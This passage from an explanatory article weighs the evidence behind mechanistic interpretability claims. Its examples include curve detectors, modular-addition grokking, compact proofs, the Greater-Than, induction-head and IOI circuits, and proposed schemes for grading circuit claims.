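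| Dataset examples | The photographs that excite it most contain curves at the expected angle, and less perfect curves excite it less | It responds to curves only in artificial images, or often responds to something else |
| Synthetic examples | It responds to drawn curves near its preferred angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners | It responds to any edge |
| Joint tuning | As researchers rotate a photograph, the neuron stops firing and the one for the next angle starts | The neurons detect different objects, not one shape at different angles |
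| Implementation | The strong weights from an earlier curve detector lie along the shape of the curve | The responses come from an unrelated computation |
| Use | Later neurons that read its output detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes | The rest of the network uses its output as a signal for something else |
| Handwritten circuit | Weights that the researchers set by hand, following their explanation, largely reproduce its responses | The explanation is too vague to produce the behaviour |

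Each argument covers weaknesses in the others. If most of the photographs that excite a neuron showed clocks, a researcher could not tell whether it detects clocks or curves. Feature visualisation helps because everything in the optimised image is there because it makes the neuron fire more. But that image shows only what excites the neuron most, so the researcher still needs the photographs to find out what else it responds to.

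Olah and colleagues admit that the neurons may also, in rare cases, fire for something other than curves, and that they don't understand many of the smaller weights. They consider it established that curves cause the neurons to fire, that each neuron prefers a different angle, and that any other triggers are rare or weak.

None of the seven arguments involves removing a neuron, so they don't show how much the classifier depends on its curve detectors. Many circuits in language models, by contrast, have ablation evidence that certain parts matter but much less evidence about what those parts compute.

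Most of the arguments carry over to language models, though some are harder to make. Researchers can easily write synthetic prompts. When inputs have a natural order, as years do, researchers can change them step by step, much as joint tuning varies the angle. They can also trace which later parts read a component's output. Feature visualisation is harder because tokens are discrete and can't change gradually as pixels can. Reading an algorithm from the weights is harder still, since attention routes information differently on every prompt and single neurons often serve several functions. Researchers can write a circuit by hand only after someone has worked out the algorithm. Programs compiled with Tracr are handwritten transformers, but they show only how a transformer could work, not how a trained one does.

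### What a second test adds

Some invented numbers show why the tests need different weaknesses. Suppose a researcher thinks an explanation has a 20% chance of being right. Right explanations pass a certain test 90% of the time, and wrong ones pass it 20% of the time. If the explanation passes, its chance of being right rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 53%

If the explanation then passes a second test with the same error rates but unrelated causes of error, the chance that it is correct rises to about 84%. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, the chance stays at 53%.

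A higher score on the first test strengthens the case for an explanation only if wrong explanations rarely score as high. Raising faithfulness from 87% to 95% adds little evidence if the ablation tends to favour wrong circuits. Repeating activation patching with different settings is useful as replication, but a flaw in the method could affect every repetition.

### An algorithm in the weights

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) presents unusually varied evidence about a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113 (for 100 and 20, the answer is 7). The network has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but it did badly on the rest for about 10,000 passes through the training data.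 Its accuracy on them then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places numbers on a circle and adds them by adding angles. At frequency k, the number a has the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The embedding supplies the sines and cosines of the angles for both inputs, a and b. The attention and MLP layers combine them using a standard identity. With A and B for the angles of a and b, it is

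cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

A similar identity gives the sine. The output weights then score each candidate answer c:

score(c) = Σ_k α_k · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Here, α_k is the weight of frequency k. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1. With a single frequency, some wrong answer would always have a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's. The network uses five frequencies, and wrong answers with a high cosine at one tend to have low cosines at others. For 100 + 20, the right answer is 7. If every weight is 1, 7 scores 5 and 8 scores about −2.

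The first evidence came from a Fourier transform of the embedding weights, which rewrites them as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a substantial size in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Any function of 113 numbers can be rewritten as a sum of waves, so the evidence is that the network used surprisingly few of them.

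The matrix that converts MLP activations into logits provided a stricter test, because the algorithm predicts that it consists of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. An approximation built from those directions had an error of less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. The algorithm also predicts the MLP layer's output in each direction, such as a multiple of cos(w_k(a + b)), and these predictions explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. Most neurons were close to a quadratic function of the sines and cosines of one frequency, as one would expect if they compute products like those in the identity.

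Nanda and colleagues then replaced the network's logits with the scoring formula, fitting only the five weights α_k. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits, of which there are about 1.44 million over all pairs of inputs. It also lowered the loss on pairs outside the training data from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Both losses are too small for the improvement to matter in practice, but it suggests that the unexplained 5% does not help the network add. This test is similar to the one with the handwritten curve detector, but it rebuilds only the network's output.

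Ablation gave the expected results. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

Analyzing the weights and running ablations help guard against different mistakes. A researcher could correctly describe a pattern in the weights that the network doesn't use, but the ablations make it very unlikely that this happened here. Ablation alone would show that five frequencies matter, but not how the network combines them. Sampling error is much less of a concern than usual because the researchers could examine every possible input.

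The explanation also helped show why the network generalises so suddenly. During training, Nanda and colleagues tracked the loss with only the key frequencies kept and with only those frequencies removed. Both measures changed gradually before the jump in accuracy. The general mechanism had formed step by step, and the jump came later, as weight decay (a training rule that shrinks weights) removed the memorised answers.

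Even this explanation is approximate at several steps, identifies no use for the sixth frequency in the embedding, and doesn't cover every network that learns the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms, and that one-layer MLPs use far more frequencies than one-layer transformers. Three years after the original study, researchers were still working out exactly how two-layer networks without attention turn Fourier features into addition (*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, 2026).

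### Predictions and proofs

A successful prediction is better evidence when the researcher made it before seeing the result, because nobody could have adjusted the explanation to fit. For example, researchers predicted from a sparse model's circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes making such predictions routine. Researchers would register a prediction before generating the test data, then check it on models they had not used to form the explanation. They would then intervene on the mechanism at several strengths, with controls, and finally test unfamiliar kinds of input. Even a successful registered prediction is weak evidence if rival explanations predict the same result, as they did for the IOI prompts that repeated both names.

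A proof can cover every input. In 2024, Gross and colleagues developed compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guaranteed minimum for a model's accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two measures of such a proof: how close the guarantee comes to the model's real accuracy, and how much computation the proof takes.

The simplest proof of a model's accuracy is to run the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model, and it is impossible for a language model. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^47 ten-token prompts.

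An explanation can reduce the work needed for a proof. In the modular addition formula, the right answer's lead over a wrong one depends only on the difference between the two answers, so a program has to calculate only 112 leads instead of comparing the right answer with 112 wrong ones for each of 12,769 pairs. It also has to bound how far the network's logits can be from the formula's. Suppose the smallest lead is 5 and no logit is off by more than 2. The lead can then shrink by at most 4, so the network must always be right. If the logits could be off by 3, the proof would not guarantee any of the network's answers, even if the network never made a mistake.

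Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that more faithful explanations led to tighter guarantees and more efficient proofs in the work by Gross and colleagues. The tightness and efficiency of a proof are therefore evidence of how faithful the underlying explanation is. However, the gains in efficiency can be modest, as they were for the permutation networks described earlier. Nobody yet knows how to obtain useful guarantees for much larger models, where superposition adds many small errors and a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine.

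### Greater-Than and induction heads

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) combined ablation with a simpler way of reading each model component's output. They prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They then added up the probabilities of the valid endings, 33 to 99, and subtracted those of the invalid two-digit endings. The difference averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts.

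The corrupted prompts had 01 as the last two digits of the start year. Path patching back from the logits led to MLP layers 8 to 11, and from there to seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9. When only the circuit's paths carried information from the original prompt, the score was 72.7%, or about 89% of the full model's. When the circuit received the corrupted prompt and the rest of the model received the original, the score fell to −36.6%. Some of that fall is probably due to spoofing, because a circuit that receives the year 01 will promote endings such as 05, which are wrong if the war began in 1732.

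Hanna and colleagues then multiplied each part's output by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes, a technique called the logit lens. The heads attend to the start year and promote that year above every other token. MLP layers 9 and 10 promote the years after it, and layer 11 promotes roughly the first fifty of those years. This suggests that the heads pass on the start year and the MLP layers make the comparison.

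The logit lens doesn't replace any activations, so its agreement with path patching is stronger evidence than a second patching score would be. But it shows only what a component's output would do if it went straight to the logits, not how later layers use it. The study also found related tasks that activate the same circuit. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and generalisation, and don't call it general mathematical ability.

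The evidence for induction heads is broader. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, part of an online framework for grading circuit claims, lists five kinds:

- attention patterns
- the way query and key weights combine with earlier heads
- a sudden change during training
- searches across different models
- ablation.

Much of the evidence on induction heads goes back to a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues. The methods have different weaknesses. For example, a head with the right attention pattern might have no effect, which ablation would reveal. But most of the methods test whether induction heads exist and matter, and only the weight analysis looks closely at how they work. In the two-layer model that Chan and colleagues studied, the usual account of how induction heads work recovered only 35% of the effect. Agreement among the methods supports only the claim that all of them tested, which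 here is less specific than the textbook algorithm.

### Proposals for grading evidence

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a principled way to choose between rival explanations, and take their criteria from the philosophy of science. An explanation must first be causal and falsifiable. After that, they give most weight to simplicity, to success on new data, and to being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it increases

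log P(data | E) − complexity of E

An explanation fails this test if a researcher could improve its fit by adding an exception without making it more complex. In their assessment, circuit studies do well on falsifiability but rarely explain different behaviours with shared principles. They regard compact proofs as promising because these reward accuracy and simplicity together. Jaburi also worked on the compact proofs for permutation networks, so this endorsement is not neutral.

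*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes axioms for what counts as a mechanistic interpretation. The axioms are inspired by a method for approximating what computer programs do.

Lan and colleagues focus more on what an outside auditor should do. They give ten steps for auditing activation patching studies, including obtaining the code and prompts, checking that the corrupted prompts still look natural, reproducing some of the results, and repeating them with other metrics and random seeds. In their invented example, researchers claim to have found the parts of a medical model that recognise heart attacks. The study passes every check until the auditors examine its metric, the probability of the label "urgent". When they instead measure the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent", several of the supposedly important parts have no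 effect or the opposite effect.

The two proposals conflict over simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a sign of truth, although they accept that interpretability has no agreed way to measure it. Lan and colleagues warn researchers against a bias towards elegant algorithms, because a model will use any shortcut that gives accurate predictions. Their argument is better, at least until someone shows that training favours mechanisms people find simple. The usual account of induction heads, for example, is simple but left out most of the effect.

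Mechanistic Validity is the most detailed of the grading schemes. It sorts claims into five tiers.

| Tier | Main requirement | Example given |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise, falsifiable claim and at least one measurement | Features that nobody has tested causally |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the parts does more damage than removing a random set of the same size | IOI circuit |
| Mechanistically supported | The parts are also sufficient and specific to the behaviour, and the result holds up when repeated | Greater-Than, induction heads |
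| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree | Induction heads, as the strongest candidate |
| Validated | The explanation covers every part within a stated scope and has predicted a new quantitative result | Modular addition |

Two further verdicts are "underdetermined", for claims with equally good rivals, and "disconfirmed", for claims that the evidence contradicts. A claim's weakest kind of evidence limits how strong a verdict it can receive. This is sensible because a high faithfulness score can't make up for missing evidence about what the circuit's parts do.

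The Mechanistic Validity site lists no author and gives its last update as 16 May 2026. There is no sign that other researchers have adopted its tiers, so they are best read as one anonymous proposal rather than a standard of the field.

### The case against checklists

A detailed form can still contain errors after it is filled in, as Mechanistic Validity's own assessments show. Its Greater-Than case study attributes the comparison to "successor heads" whose weights encode the order of the years, whereas Hanna and colleagues attribute it to MLP layers. The case study also says that isolating the circuit was not the main method, although the 89% figure came from that test. The IOI case study gives 87% as the drop in logit difference when the circuit is ablated, but 87% is what remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

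The grades and their requirements are also inconsistent, which a reader who saw only the final grade couldn't tell. "Verdicts" places Greater-Than in the third tier, while the case study places it in the second. The second tier fits the site's rules better, since the third requires evidence of reliability and calibration, and the case study marks both as "not reported". Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* requires at least two types of ablation for the third tier, while "Verdicts" would accept different prompt templates and random seeds instead.

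A checklist can also reject a correct explanation. Lan and colleagues state a minimality condition: removing any single part of a circuit must make it match the model less well. The earlier model has two routes to the same answer, so a complete circuit for it would fail this condition. An auditor who applied the condition strictly would tell the researchers to delete a route that the model has. The same paper also warns against ignoring redundant routes, so its items can conflict.

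Required scores create bad incentives as well. If reviewers insisted on 85% faithfulness, researchers would have a reason to choose whichever ablation reached it.

Lan and colleagues anticipate some of these problems. They want guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They reject the objection that the field is too young for standards, arguing that standards will be harder to introduce once there are many more studies to organise. Medicine offers some support for grading, as its GRADE system has used four levels of certainty since 2004. Mechanistic Validity cites as a model the nine criteria for causation that Hill proposed for epidemiology in 1965, but even Hill did not mean them as a checklist.

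The objections apply most strongly to using a checklist to certify an explanation. A checklist takes little effort to use and can be very helpful for noticing a missing control.

### Four explanations compared

An alternative to grading explanations is to answer the same questions about each one: exactly what the evidence supports, which tests support it, whether a single flaw could have made all of those tests give wrong results, and what could still be wrong.

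| Explanation | Claim supported | Tests | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | One small transformer adds by combining angles at five frequencies | Structure of the weights, a formula in place of the logits, and ablation of frequencies. These have clearly different weaknesses. | The match is approximate, and networks trained differently can use other mechanisms |
| Induction heads | Heads in many models continue repeated sequences and affect predictions | Attention patterns, weights, training history, comparison of models, and ablation. These also have different weaknesses. | The usual account of how they work is incomplete |
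| IOI circuit | On the tested templates, the listed heads do much of the work of choosing between two names, mainly through a position signal | Path patching, isolation, altered prompts, and a check that the Name Movers' weights copy names. Most of these replace activations. | The score depends on the ablation, the circuit fails the hardest completeness tests, and the early heads are less well tested |
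| Greater-Than circuit | Seven heads pass on the start year, and late MLP layers favour later years | Path patching, isolation, removal, and the logit lens. The first three rely on the same corrupted prompts. | Many edges seem unnecessary, and different searches find different circuits |

The modular addition evidence is the strongest of the four because it covers the whole path from the embedding to the logits. The IOI study has direct evidence from the weights only for heads near the output, so a problem with activation patching would affect most of the explanation. Greater-Than has a similar weakness, though the logit lens gives some independent support for the roles of its heads and MLP layers.

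The IOI circuit has also done less well in a little-known test. Lan and colleagues describe an online comment in which a researcher applied causal scrubbing to the circuit and recovered only fractions of the original logit difference. The researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers, so they don't refute the explanation. But the test deserves a full published study because it checks what the heads are supposed to compute, not just which heads are involved.
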